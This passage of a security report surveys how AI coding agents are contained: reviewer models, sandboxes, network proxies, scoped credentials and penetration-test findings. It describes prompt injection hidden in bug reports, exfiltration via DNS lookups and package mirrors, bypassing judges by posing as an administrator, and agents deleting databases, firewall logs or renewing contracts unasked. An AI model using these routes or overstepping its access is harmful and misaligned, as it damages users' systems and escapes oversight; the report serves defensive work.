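| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overeager agents | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The two products' rates aren't comparable because each company wrote its own tests. OpenAI also doesn't give a direct rate of false alarms. Its closest figure is that auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of the requests that users had approved. Users approve so many requests, however, that some of the remaining 0.9 per cent may have been correct refusals.

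Auto mode and the testers can be compared directly only on the planted commands, where auto mode did far better. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. If both had reviewed every command, the share missed would have fallen only from 11 per cent to about 10.4 per cent. At an 11 per cent miss rate, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one of ten dangerous commands gets through. If the ten came in a row, the three-refusal limit would reduce this chance to about 30 per cent, because the agent would usually have to stop before trying them all.

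Outside tests gave mixed results. The research company Apollo wrote synthetic attacks for Anthropic. Auto mode missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the code and where it was going. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in a harsher test, with 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, auto mode missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions. Many of these were edits to project files, which never reach the reviewer. Not reviewing such edits is reasonable for ordinary source code, but riskier when a project file controls live servers.

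Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, but this is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect because an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded without it. The effect was clearer with an OpenAI model, where auto-review cut the attack success rate from 19 to 5.8 per cent. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

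Trębacz and colleagues caution that people can mislead auto-review. It also wasn't built to catch a model that hides its intentions, which they say could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where auto-review doesn't check actions.

### Which actions should still wait for a person

Routine approval prompts interrupt work, people rarely catch the dangerous requests, and the annoyance leads users to turn the prompts off. Keeping agents in a sandbox and asking for approval only when they need to leave it removes most of these prompts. People seem more careful with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect preference rather than danger, but they show that users are reading the plans.

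The case for asking a person is much stronger for irreversible actions. These are rare enough that reviewers can examine each one, and the user may have information that the model lacks, such as which database customers depend on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself.

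These actions are hard to identify in advance. OpenAI's documentation from March 2026 says Codex always asks for approval before using a connected app or tool marked as destructive, but this works only if the tool's maker has marked it. A script with an ordinary name can also hide a deletion. Asking for approval isn't enough if the prompt omits information the reviewer needs. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action. A list of what Terraform was about to delete would have helped Grigorev more than the agent's explanation.

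Where possible, making an action reversible is safer than asking someone to approve it. Railway's 48-hour delay works even when nobody reads a prompt, provided someone notices the loss in time. The same approach doesn't work for leaked data, because although a company can cancel a stolen key, it can't undo the disclosure of its source code. By August 2026, auto mode had a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

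## From late 2025: isolating the agent's commands from the host and the network

Permission rules and reviewing models check a command before it runs, whereas a sandbox restricts the process while it runs. If a test script tries to read a `.env` file that the sandbox makes off-limits, the operating system blocks the read, no matter what the command looked like or who approved it.

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox restricts access to both files and the network. A hijacked agent could send out any keys it can read if the network were open, and it could change system files to get its network access back if file access were unrestricted.

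### Rules enforced by the operating system

A program opens files and connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The lightest kind of sandbox has the kernel refuse some of these requests. On Linux, Landlock limits which folders a process may read or write, and seccomp blocks chosen types of system call. Apple's Seatbelt does a similar job on Macs, and Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* notes that Chrome and Apple's own applications also use it. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex uses Seatbelt on Macs and Landlock with seccomp on Linux. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, which gives a process its own restricted view of the files and the network.

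These sandboxes start fast, and the agent can use the programs already on the developer's machine. But its commands share the host's kernel, so a command that exploits a kernel bug may bypass all the sandbox's rules.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor, a small program that runs outside the sandbox. The kernel alone enforces fixed rules, such as which folders are writable. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what a program is doing at that moment, such as which site it is trying to contact. The kernel pauses the request while the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and uses it to open the connection itself. Without the copy, a malicious program could change the address after the check. Sandlock can also hold an agent's file changes until the user accepts or discards them.

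On an ordinary workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Docker, the best-known container software, took 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same trivial command. A Redis database ran as fast in Sandlock as with no sandbox, and at about three-quarters of that speed in Docker. A short message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20 when they passed through the supervisor, which is still negligible next to a call to a language model.

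Sandlock passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, but these were simple attempts to exceed a limit, such as reading a forbidden folder, and none tried to break the sandbox itself. Wang and Zheng leave kernel bugs out of scope, and recommend a small virtual machine when mutually hostile users share a computer.

### Containers and gVisor

A container gives a program its own set of files and its own view of processes and the network. The developer's home folder is absent unless someone attaches it, and a team can give every agent an identical environment. But containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them, as Ghosh (2026) points out in *Tracekit Box*. An agent can trigger such a bug by accident, as the DeepSeek agent did when its text search crashed a kernel.

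*Steerability via constraints* (2026) treats containers as the weaker choice for this reason. The system it describes uses them only when the agent needs a graphics processor, which is awkward to share with a virtual machine. These containers have a read-only system disk, no special privileges and at most 200 processes.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, in what programmers call user space, and handles the container's system calls itself. An agent that attacks "the kernel" therefore hits gVisor first. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, runs on it.

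This isolation slows some operations. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, reports a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and a 20 to 40 per cent slowdown when reading files in sequence. It calls this acceptable because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. That is reasonable for an agent that mostly waits for the model, but less so for one that compiles a large program and reads thousands of files between responses. Wang and Zheng add that some build tools depend on details of the normal kernel and may have trouble with gVisor.

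### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Firecracker and Kata Containers keep the machine small enough to start one for each job. An agent that takes complete control of the kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, it would have to break the program that simulates the hardware, and Firecracker simulates only a few devices, which leaves little to attack. The extra kernel uses memory, and the developer has to do extra work to share files, network ports and logins.

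In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) tried to remove that extra work for people using Claude Code on a Mac. One command starts a fresh virtual machine with the current folder attached and Claude Code installed. Copy and paste work between the Mac and the virtual machine, and if the agent starts a web server, it appears on the Mac automatically. Users can save installed packages for next time.

Some of these conveniences weaken the isolation. The agent can delete anything in the attached folder, and automatic port sharing could expose a malicious service to the Mac. SideKernel's network switch blocks everything except Anthropic's interface for Claude. It can't also allow a package registry, so a user who wants the agent to install something has to give it access to the whole internet.

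Prasakis measured features instead of speed, so SideKernel has no published run-time overhead to compare with Sandlock's. SideKernel passed 19 of the 23 tests, one of which checked whether a large file survives the transfer. Docker Sandboxes, a free commercial product, also passed 19, and three other systems passed 12. Prasakis chose the tests and built one of the products. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

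### Keeping the supervisor out of the agent's reach

An agent might also attack the supervisor. If the two run in the same virtual machine, an agent that takes over the machine can change the supervisor's rules and logs. If the supervisor runs on the host, an agent that escapes to the host can do the same.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and its supervisor in separate encrypted virtual machines. The processor protects each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host's operating system. The agent's machine has no disk or network card, only one channel for files and one for connections. Both lead to the supervisor's machine, which checks each request and then carries it out. Before opening a new encrypted web connection, the supervisor waits until a record of it is stored in an outside ledger that accepts additions but no changes. An agent that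 later took over the supervisor could add false entries but couldn't erase the old ones.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each. The average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7 per cent. The increase is small because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Local work alone took 33 per cent longer, and data transfer between agent and supervisor slowed by 51 to 70 per cent. The ledger added another 4 per cent to the total. These figures are approximate because no processor with the required Arm features was on sale, so the team imitated those features on a development board. The team did not check whether the agents did the tasks correctly.

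The start times in this table are Wang and Zheng's approximate figures.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock, seccomp, Seatbelt | Kernel and installed programs | Kernel bugs | 6 ms to start Sandlock, 30 ms for bubblewrap |
| Container | Kernel | Kernel bugs | 300 ms to start Docker |
| gVisor | Host kernel, behind gVisor's own | Bugs in gVisor; some tools don't work | 200 ms to start; slower file reads |
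| Small virtual machine | Hardware, and the program that simulates devices | Bugs in that program | 100 ms to start Firecracker; memory for a second kernel |
| Paired encrypted machines | Hardware and low-level firmware | Bugs in the firmware or supervisor | Tasks 7% longer in Airlock |

Firecracker isolates more strongly than Docker, yet in these figures it starts in a third of the time. The main reasons to prefer a container are therefore support for graphics processors and familiar tools.

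### Cutting off the network

Any of these sandboxes can leave the network open, so operators have to restrict it separately. The simplest rule is to allow no connections. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this as the default for Codex. The agent can still work, because the harness contacts the model from outside the command sandbox.

Installing packages requires a network connection. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex installs the listed packages in a set-up phase with network access, and then the agent works offline by default. The service also removes any secrets used in the set-up before the agent starts. This arrangement works well when the developer knows in advance what the agent will need.

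Otherwise, the usual solution is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the agent and checks each one against a list of permitted addresses. In Claude Code, the list starts empty. Sandboxed commands have no other route to the network, so a program that doesn't use the proxy can't connect. Anthropic warns that most database drivers can't connect for this reason, even when the database's address is on the list.

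A computer has to look up a website's numerical address before contacting it. The lookup itself sends a message to an outside server, so an agent can use lookups to communicate with the outside if the network filter doesn't cover them. Ghosh cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which an agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot this way. Ghosh's own system, Tracekit Box, gives each agent a Firecracker virtual machine with no network card. The machine can't perform lookups, so the proxy on the host does them.

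The proxy must also check the address that a lookup returns. A permitted name might lead to a private machine inside the company, or to the address from which cloud servers collect their credentials. The address can also change between the check and the connection. Ghosh's proxy refuses private addresses and connects to exactly the address it checked. Sandlock looks up every permitted name once, at the start, and keeps the result. The proxy in Claude Code refuses the cloud-credential address but allows a permitted company name that leads to a private machine, because developers often need internal servers.

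Even with these measures, the list controls only which sites the agent contacts. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so a rule that permits github.com covers an attacker's repository as well as the developer's. Claude Code's proxy doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so it can't tell the two apart. It also relies on the site name that the program supplies, and Anthropic says a program could use that name to disguise a connection to another site. Other services fetch material for their visitors. Ghosh gives the example of the Go programming language's public package proxy, which could pass an agent's data on to a third party. At OpenAI in July 2026, agents got out through a package mirror they were allowed to use.

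Narrower rules reduce this risk. Sandlock can permit only certain kinds of request to certain parts of a site, for instance downloads but not uploads. To apply these rules to encrypted sites, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and the developer must install a certificate in the sandbox so that programs trust the proxy.

### Every effect has to pass through the sandbox

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare an agent with an operating system in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, the harness to the kernel, and tools to system calls. They argue that a harness should stay secure even when the model is tricked, as a good operating system does when a user is tricked.

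An operating system stops programs from reading each other's memory, and processors can refuse to run data as code. Agents have no reliable equivalent of either protection because the results of all their tools go into the same prompt as their instructions.

Pirch and colleagues state a general rule that a sandbox protects only if all relevant effects pass through it. They tested four open-source assistants in their recommended set-ups, with 16 attacks and up to three attempts at each. These assistants handle messages and files for their users and are less restricted than most coding agents. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed against all 16. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container with a network filter, stopped four of the five attacks aimed at the sandbox and prevented the agent from fetching arbitrary web pages. But 11 of the 16 attacks still worked, including reading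 other users' conversations and altering the log. A sandbox around the whole assistant does little to protect one user's data from another user of the same assistant.

IronClaw, an assistant built with security as its main aim, runs many of its tools in separate sandboxes. It prevented the theft of stored credentials, but a small mistake let an attacker change its configuration.

Claude Code's sandbox also has exceptions. It covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools or any connected tools from other suppliers. A sandbox rule that blocks access to a file therefore doesn't stop the agent's file-reading tool from opening it. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so users who need it have to exempt it, and exempted commands run with the developer's full access.

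Commands can also run outside the sandbox when a user thinks it is on. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. The agent may also ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and an existing "allow" rule for that command approves the rerun without a prompt. Users can turn off both behaviours. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a sandbox, container or virtual machine, so that the file tools and connected tools run inside it too.

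### A policy for one repository

Suppose a developer wants an agent to edit one JavaScript project and install packages from npm. This policy puts the whole agent inside the sandbox, so the same rules apply to its file tools and its commands.

| | Permitted | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Readable paths | The project; system programs and libraries; the agent's own settings and login | The rest of the home folder, including SSH keys and other projects; the project's `.env` files |
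| Writable paths | The project's source files; `node_modules`, where npm puts packages; npm's cache; a temporary folder; the agent's session records | `.git`; editor settings; terminal start-up files; the agent's settings |
| Permitted addresses | `registry.npmjs.org` and the model provider's address, for encrypted web traffic only | Everything else, including `github.com` |

The paths closed to writing all hold files that other programs load or run automatically. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, forbids writing to `.git` even if the agent asks, because a script placed there could later run outside the sandbox. The developer therefore has to make the commits. By default, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands commit but protects the scripts and configuration inside `.git`.

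Blocking every process from reading `.env` fixes the gap in Anthropic's sample permission file, but it may break tests that need settings from that file. If it does, the developer can supply a version with harmless test passwords. The agent's own login credentials are still readable unless a proxy outside the sandbox adds them to requests.

If an agent had installed the malicious Nx release under this policy, the malware could not have read the developer's SSH keys or posted anything to GitHub, but it could still have read and changed the whole project. npm's registry accepts uploads, so malware with its own npm account might send the source there. A rule that permits only downloads would block this, though a download request still contains some text chosen by the sender. The model provider's address is harder to restrict because the agent has to send text there to work.

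A greater risk may come after the agent finishes, if the developer runs the project in an ordinary terminal. Any malicious code in the project then runs with the developer's full access. Reviewing the agent's edits helps, but few people read the packages installed in `node_modules`. It is safer to run the project in the sandbox too, at least until someone has checked the new packages.

### How much should isolation carry?

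The argument for relying mainly on isolation is that it doesn't depend on a person or a reviewing model recognising dangerous commands. Both miss some, but a sandbox blocks access to a closed folder on every attempt unless the agent finds a bug or an exception. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic calls this a "hard boundary" and says credentials that never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself.

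The objection is that agents need access to be useful. Wang and Zheng concede that a legitimate step often needs private data, untrusted text and an outside connection. Together, these allow an attacker to steal the data by planting an instruction in the text. A sandbox around a single process can't remove any of the three without stopping the work. They suggest dividing the job into stages so that no stage has both network access and access to the untrusted text. Sandlock can enforce such a division, but the developer has to find one that works, and some jobs may not have one.

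Most published measurements count interruptions. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. Cursor found that sandboxed agents stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones, and that they most often ask to leave the sandbox for internet access. Both companies sell coding agents, and both compare sandboxes with constant approval prompts, not with unrestricted access.

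There is less evidence on whether agents can still finish their work. The closest figure comes from Amazon's test of known-correct solutions, where cutting off outbound access changed about 2 per cent of the verdicts. An agent still searching for a solution might need the network more.

For ordinary programming the loss seems small, and a short list of permitted addresses should recover much of it. Isolation helps least when the agent's task requires the dangerous access. A sandbox that let Grigorev's agent move his website would also have let it delete the database. In such cases, protection has to come from narrower credentials or reversible deletion.

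Many developers run coding agents without a sandbox. Of 68 users of coding agents in Prasakis's survey, 26 ran one, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Prasakis recruited them through personal contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and a Georgia Tech course, and a third worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among developers in general. But 7 of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. If all 7 had it switched on, the share with no isolation would fall from 62 to 51 per cent.

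Among the 33 people who had used a sandbox, the most common complaints were setting everything up again and getting the network to work, with 8 each. Only 4 said it was slow. Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult, so inconvenience explains little of why people don't use one. Defaults probably matter more than speed, since 59 of the 68 people used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default.

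## 2025 to August 2026: giving agents their own identity and limited access

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach from its own machine. But much of the work companies want from agents happens on other systems, such as a payment service or a customer database. The agent needs a credential to use these systems, and the damage it can do there depends largely on what the credential permits.

### Why a valid credential is not enough

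When a service receives a token, it checks that the token is genuine and covers the requested action, but not whether anyone wanted the action. That mattered less when the token's holder was an employee, who would usually ask before doing something odd, or an ordinary program, which could only follow steps its developers had written.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing isn't interrupted. The payment system may allow the renewal because the supplier and the amount are within its rules. But renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would have recognised a new commitment and asked someone, and ordinary payment software would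 have stopped because its rules don't cover renewals.

Attackers can exploit the same gap. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this kind of agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights on their behalf. The company is slow to notice because its logs show a trusted agent doing what its credential allows.

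The trick doesn't have to be technical. In another of the agencies' examples, an insider outside the IT team asks an agent that installs security updates to clean up the firewall logs as well. The agent has permission to write almost anywhere, so it deletes them. The system identifies the agent but doesn't check whether the person asking is allowed to have the logs deleted.

### Narrowing the agent's access

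Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a private repository and propose the change for review. The quickest way is to give the agent the developer's own GitHub token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this kind of sharing as common. With a shared token, GitHub's records attribute the agent's actions to the developer, and cancelling the token locks out the developer as well as the agent.

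A separate identity for each agent fixes both problems. The six agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic key or certificate, which NIST says companies can already issue with SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs. Several agents shouldn't share one identity, because the credential then doesn't show which of them made a request. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one until July 2026. Separate identities are harder to arrange for consumers' agents. An online shop may not be able to distinguish a customer from an agent that logs in with the customer's password, and standards for giving such agents their own login are at an early stage.

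The service also needs a record of who the agent is acting for. In OpenAI's design, a user's request creates a task token that records the user, the agent's running program and the purpose of the job. A service can then refuse anything the user couldn't have done directly, which would have protected the firewall logs. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, it should pass on the record too, and each handover should only reduce the rights. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, is meant to carry such a record along a chain of people and agents.

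#### Rights for a task

Companies usually grant access by role. A "coding agent" role tends to accumulate access to every repository that any coding job has needed, so an agent fixing one failing test could read all of them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) argues that roles are too coarse for agents, whose actions depend partly on text from strangers. It recommends that access also depend on the user, the owner of the repository, the sensitivity of the data and the current task. The agent fixing the test would then get permission to read one repository and open a draft proposal there, but not to merge the change.

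OpenAI has the agent exchange its task token for narrower credentials, each meant for one resource and action. This lets the company refuse access before the agent contacts the service. The service should still check every later request. The six agencies give the example of a customer-support agent that checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can use those old permission decisions to reach account functions, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

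Somebody has to decide what access each task needs, which is difficult when the task is vague or changing. The Frontier Model Forum lists "adaptive least privilege" among its open research questions. This means granting a permission when a step requires it and removing it straight afterwards. It works poorly for recurring jobs. For example, a user who wants an agent to update a calendar from their inbox every morning doesn't want to approve inbox access each time.

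#### Tokens that expire

A thief can use a stolen key for 8,640 times as long if it is valid for 90 days rather than 15 minutes. According to *Credential Lifecycle Management for AI Agents*, temporary credentials for a role in Amazon's cloud last one hour by default and can be set to last anywhere from 15 minutes to 12 hours.

| What happens | Key valid for 90 days | Token valid for 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
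| A thief finds it in a log a day after issue | Works for another 89 days | Has expired |
| Malware sends it to a thief who uses it within a minute | Works | Works |
| The agent misuses it during the task | Works | Works |
| The thief also gets the means of renewing it | Makes little difference | Lasts as long as renewal does |
| The owner notices a leak after a day | Must cancel the key | Has nothing left to cancel, but must still check for damage |

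The main benefit of short-lived tokens is that they expire even if nobody notices a theft. In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI*, nearly a quarter of organisations took more than a day to replace or cancel a credential after a possible leak. A 15-minute token would have expired long before then.

An agent can do serious damage before a 15-minute token expires; the one that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Expiry also doesn't undo damage already done or stop a thief from using the token to create a longer-lasting key. A token that could only manage web domains would have helped PocketOS more.

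Even a 15-minute token may last longer than the task it was issued for. The Cloud Security Alliance imagines 100 agents that each run 1,000 two-minute tasks a day, with a new 15-minute token for each task. It calculates that the tokens stay valid for a total of 21,666 hours a day after their tasks end. But an agent would need more than 33 hours to run 1,000 two-minute tasks one after another. With 720 tasks per agent, the most that fit into a day, the total is 15,600 hours. The Alliance proposes tokens that expire when the task ends. An agent that needs longer can renew its token a limited number of times, but renewal never adds permissions.

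Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A service can instead require proof that the sender holds a matching private key, so a copied token, such as one found in a log, is useless on its own. This gives less protection against malicious code running beside the agent, which may be able to use the private key too.

#### Keeping the key outside the sandbox

The agent doesn't need to hold the token. In the example, its command sends a request to GitHub without a valid token. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the request's destination and action, adds the real token and forwards the request. The reply comes back without the token. Malware in the sandbox therefore can't steal the token, and no one can trick the agent into revealing it.

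Agents change the usual advice on storing secrets. Developers commonly pass keys to a program as environment variables, which are settings held in memory, so that the keys never reach the disk. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* explains that this is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in that environment, but an agent that can run commands can display the variables.

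A proxy makes the agent's token harder to steal, but the agent can still misuse the token in any way that the proxy's rules and the token's permissions allow. For example, if the proxy checks only that a request is going to GitHub and the token permits deletion, the agent can delete a repository.

#### A list of agents, each with an owner

None of this helps with an agent the security team doesn't know about. OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory of every agent, including pilots, with its purpose, the systems and data it can reach, the actions it can take and an accountable owner. The six agencies add that services should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the inventory, and that operators should regularly compare the inventory with the agents actually running.

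In an emergency, the owner needs to be able to stop an agent's task and, separately, revoke its credentials. Stopping the task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. A proxy that issues tokens can refuse to issue more, but OpenAI warns that those already issued keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. If the inventory records which credentials belong to which agent, the responder doesn't have to look for them during the incident.

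### What testers found in working systems

NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Most were connected to a chat service. When the team could exploit an agent, it usually found the same four failures, whichever harness the agent used:

- anyone on the internal network could give the agent instructions
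- the agent's tools let it run arbitrary code
- nothing limited outgoing connections
- the agent could read secrets in plain text

NVIDIA describes the lack of access control as the most common problem. Several agents held the credentials of individual employees but answered any authorised user of the network, so a colleague could use an employee's access by asking the agent. NVIDIA's team was often able to collect the credentials and use them elsewhere. It found them in project files, command histories and environment variables. Some were refresh tokens, which can obtain new access tokens after the old ones expire.

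Tight egress control slowed the testers but did not protect the secrets. They had to do everything through the agent, which was less reliable because it sometimes refused and they had to start again. They still got several secrets by gradually leading the agent to reveal them in the chat. The chat was a permitted channel, and a filter on network addresses doesn't examine what is said there.

NVIDIA also reports that its team routinely got past standing instructions to the model and past second models that judge its inputs or outputs. Claiming to be an administrator debugging the system often worked. These results are worse than the measurements of Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewing models would suggest. But a skilled tester who can try repeatedly is harder to stop than a fixed set of dangerous commands, and the judges NVIDIA encountered may have been much simpler. NVIDIA ranks using a recent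 model as the judge last among its controls, behind access control, sandboxing, egress limits and protection of secrets.

NVIDIA doesn't give the number of agents it tested or the share that failed, so its findings show which weaknesses recur but not how common they are. It makes OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends, but it also names Docker and virtual machines as alternatives.

#### Two penetration tests at IBM

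Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research describe penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) of two proprietary agent systems in 2025. They wanted to know whether stricter company reviews had prevented the flaws that researchers kept finding in open-source agents.

One system was an assistant that diagnoses bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. The testers had its source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and attacked a copy in an isolated environment. They found that a stranger who could only file a bug report could take control of the assistant's container by hiding instructions in the report's formatting, where GitHub doesn't display them. A repository owner would see nothing wrong with the report and ask the assistant to investigate, and the assistant would read the hidden text.

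Three controls failed in turn. The development team treated the owner's request as consent to anything the agent did, but the owner couldn't see what they were consenting to. The list of permitted commands included some with little-known features that start other programs. The container then allowed outbound connections and could reach cloud storage holding copies of other repositories that used the assistant. Limiting access to the repository in the bug report would have protected the rest even after the other controls failed.

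The other system let customers build chat agents from ready-made tools. Users could also write their own tools, and a testing feature ran their code directly, bypassing the model and its safety training. When the testers asked the model for code that would open a connection back to them, it noted that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. Inside the container, the testers found certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some data also carried over between containers, so one customer could have seen another's files.

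The companies already monitored the clouds these systems ran on, looking for suspicious traffic from outside, but the agents' actions came from trusted internal services and raised no alarm. The agents' steps weren't always logged, so an investigator might have had trouble working out why an agent had done something.

To see whether security had improved, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. It had many more defences, mostly lists of permitted users and tools, but the lists applied at several levels, and complicated rules decided which took priority. A user could easily write a policy that did something other than they intended, and an automated audit wouldn't catch the mistake because the policy was valid. OpenClaw is a different product from the two they had tested, so the review is weak evidence of whether those two improved.

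The tests covered only two systems and include no success rates. They do show that a company's internal review can miss basic faults, and their findings overlap heavily with NVIDIA's. In both sets of tests, agents ran arbitrary code on machines that had open network access and could reach sensitive material.

### What the 2026 guidance asks of an operator

The six agencies divide the risks of agents into five kinds. Privilege risks come from agents with too much access or stolen identities. Design and configuration risks include permissions that the system checks only once. Behaviour risks come from agents that an attacker manipulates or that pursue a goal in an unintended way, such as disabling security updates because restarts would reduce uptime. Structural risks arise because agents and tools depend on each other, so one failure spreads. Accountability risks arise when a chain of agents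 makes a decision and nobody can work out which agent caused an error. The categories overlap a good deal. For example, the procurement agent had too much access and also produced misleading logs.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never give them broad access, and extend their independence in stages. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs to be done at all. For any agents that organisations do use, the agencies recommend many controls, including that people rather than agents decide which actions need approval, that agents have no write access to logs, and that an agent present fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged action.

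OpenAI's guide has no comparable limit on sensitive work. It advises companies to start with a clearly defined purpose and expand once they have evidence that the limits hold. To compare deployments, OpenAI suggests asking what the most consequential thing is that an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make a decision. An agent may need approval to send a reply to a customer, but by then it has already read the customer's records. OpenAI also argues that controls which obstruct ordinary work push employees towards unsupervised tools. It has an interest in companies using more agents, though the many Claude Code users who switched off their prompts are evidence for its point.

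The Frontier Model Forum more tentatively offers a rule of thumb from Meta that an agent shouldn't combine all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, at least in higher-risk uses. An email agent could satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders or by sending messages only to approved recipients.

| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May | Frontier Model Forum, June | OpenAI, August |
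|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive | Depends on the use; weigh usability against security | No category excluded; begin with a clear purpose |
| Agent identity | A cryptographic identity for every agent | An open research question | Linked identities for the user, the running agent and the task |
| Permissions | The minimum for the task; temporary credentials for privileged actions | Temporary permissions are promising but awkward for recurring jobs | Short-lived credentials for one resource and action |
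| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions, if people actually read the request | Before consequential actions, so that routine ones can proceed |

All three recommend limits that hold even when the model is mistaken or manipulated, and human approval for the most serious actions. NIST's post is more cautious about approval, comparing it to attacks in which a thief sends login requests to someone's phone until they tap "allow". It adds that an agent that can ask its user questions can also ask for their password, which would let it impersonate them.

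NIST has not yet produced detailed controls for agents. Its SP 800-53 catalogue lists security controls for information systems, and an overlay adapts those controls to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to write five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026. When NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 to follow an executive order on terminology, the project's page still listed no draft for agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists an agent overlay among the most repeated requests in the March 2026 filings to NIST.

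NIST's work on identity is a little further along. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. In September NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens. Operators who want official instructions for agents therefore have to assemble them from documents written for other software, or follow the six agencies' list.

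### Which advice rests on measurement

The six agencies and OpenAI illustrate their advice with invented scenarios, and the Frontier Model Forum based its brief on discussions with security experts. None of these three sources describes an experiment that compares agents with and without the controls it recommends.

The field tests most strongly support some of the simplest measures. NVIDIA's testers found agents much harder to attack when they ignored unauthorised users, and the testers had to work more slowly when the network was closed. They also repeatedly obtained secrets that the agent could read. These are skilled attackers' observations rather than measured effects, but they agree with IBM's results and with how the attacks work.

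The main argument for short-lived tokens is that they give thieves less time to use a stolen one. This is sound, but how much harm it prevents depends on how quickly thieves act, and the guides have no figures on that. Some of the agencies' more elaborate suggestions, such as trust scores for agents or having several agents vote on an action, have less support. Voting could fail badly if the agents run on the same model and make the same mistake. An operator with limited time would do better to restrict who can instruct the agent and remove its long-lived keys.

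### Old controls or new ones?

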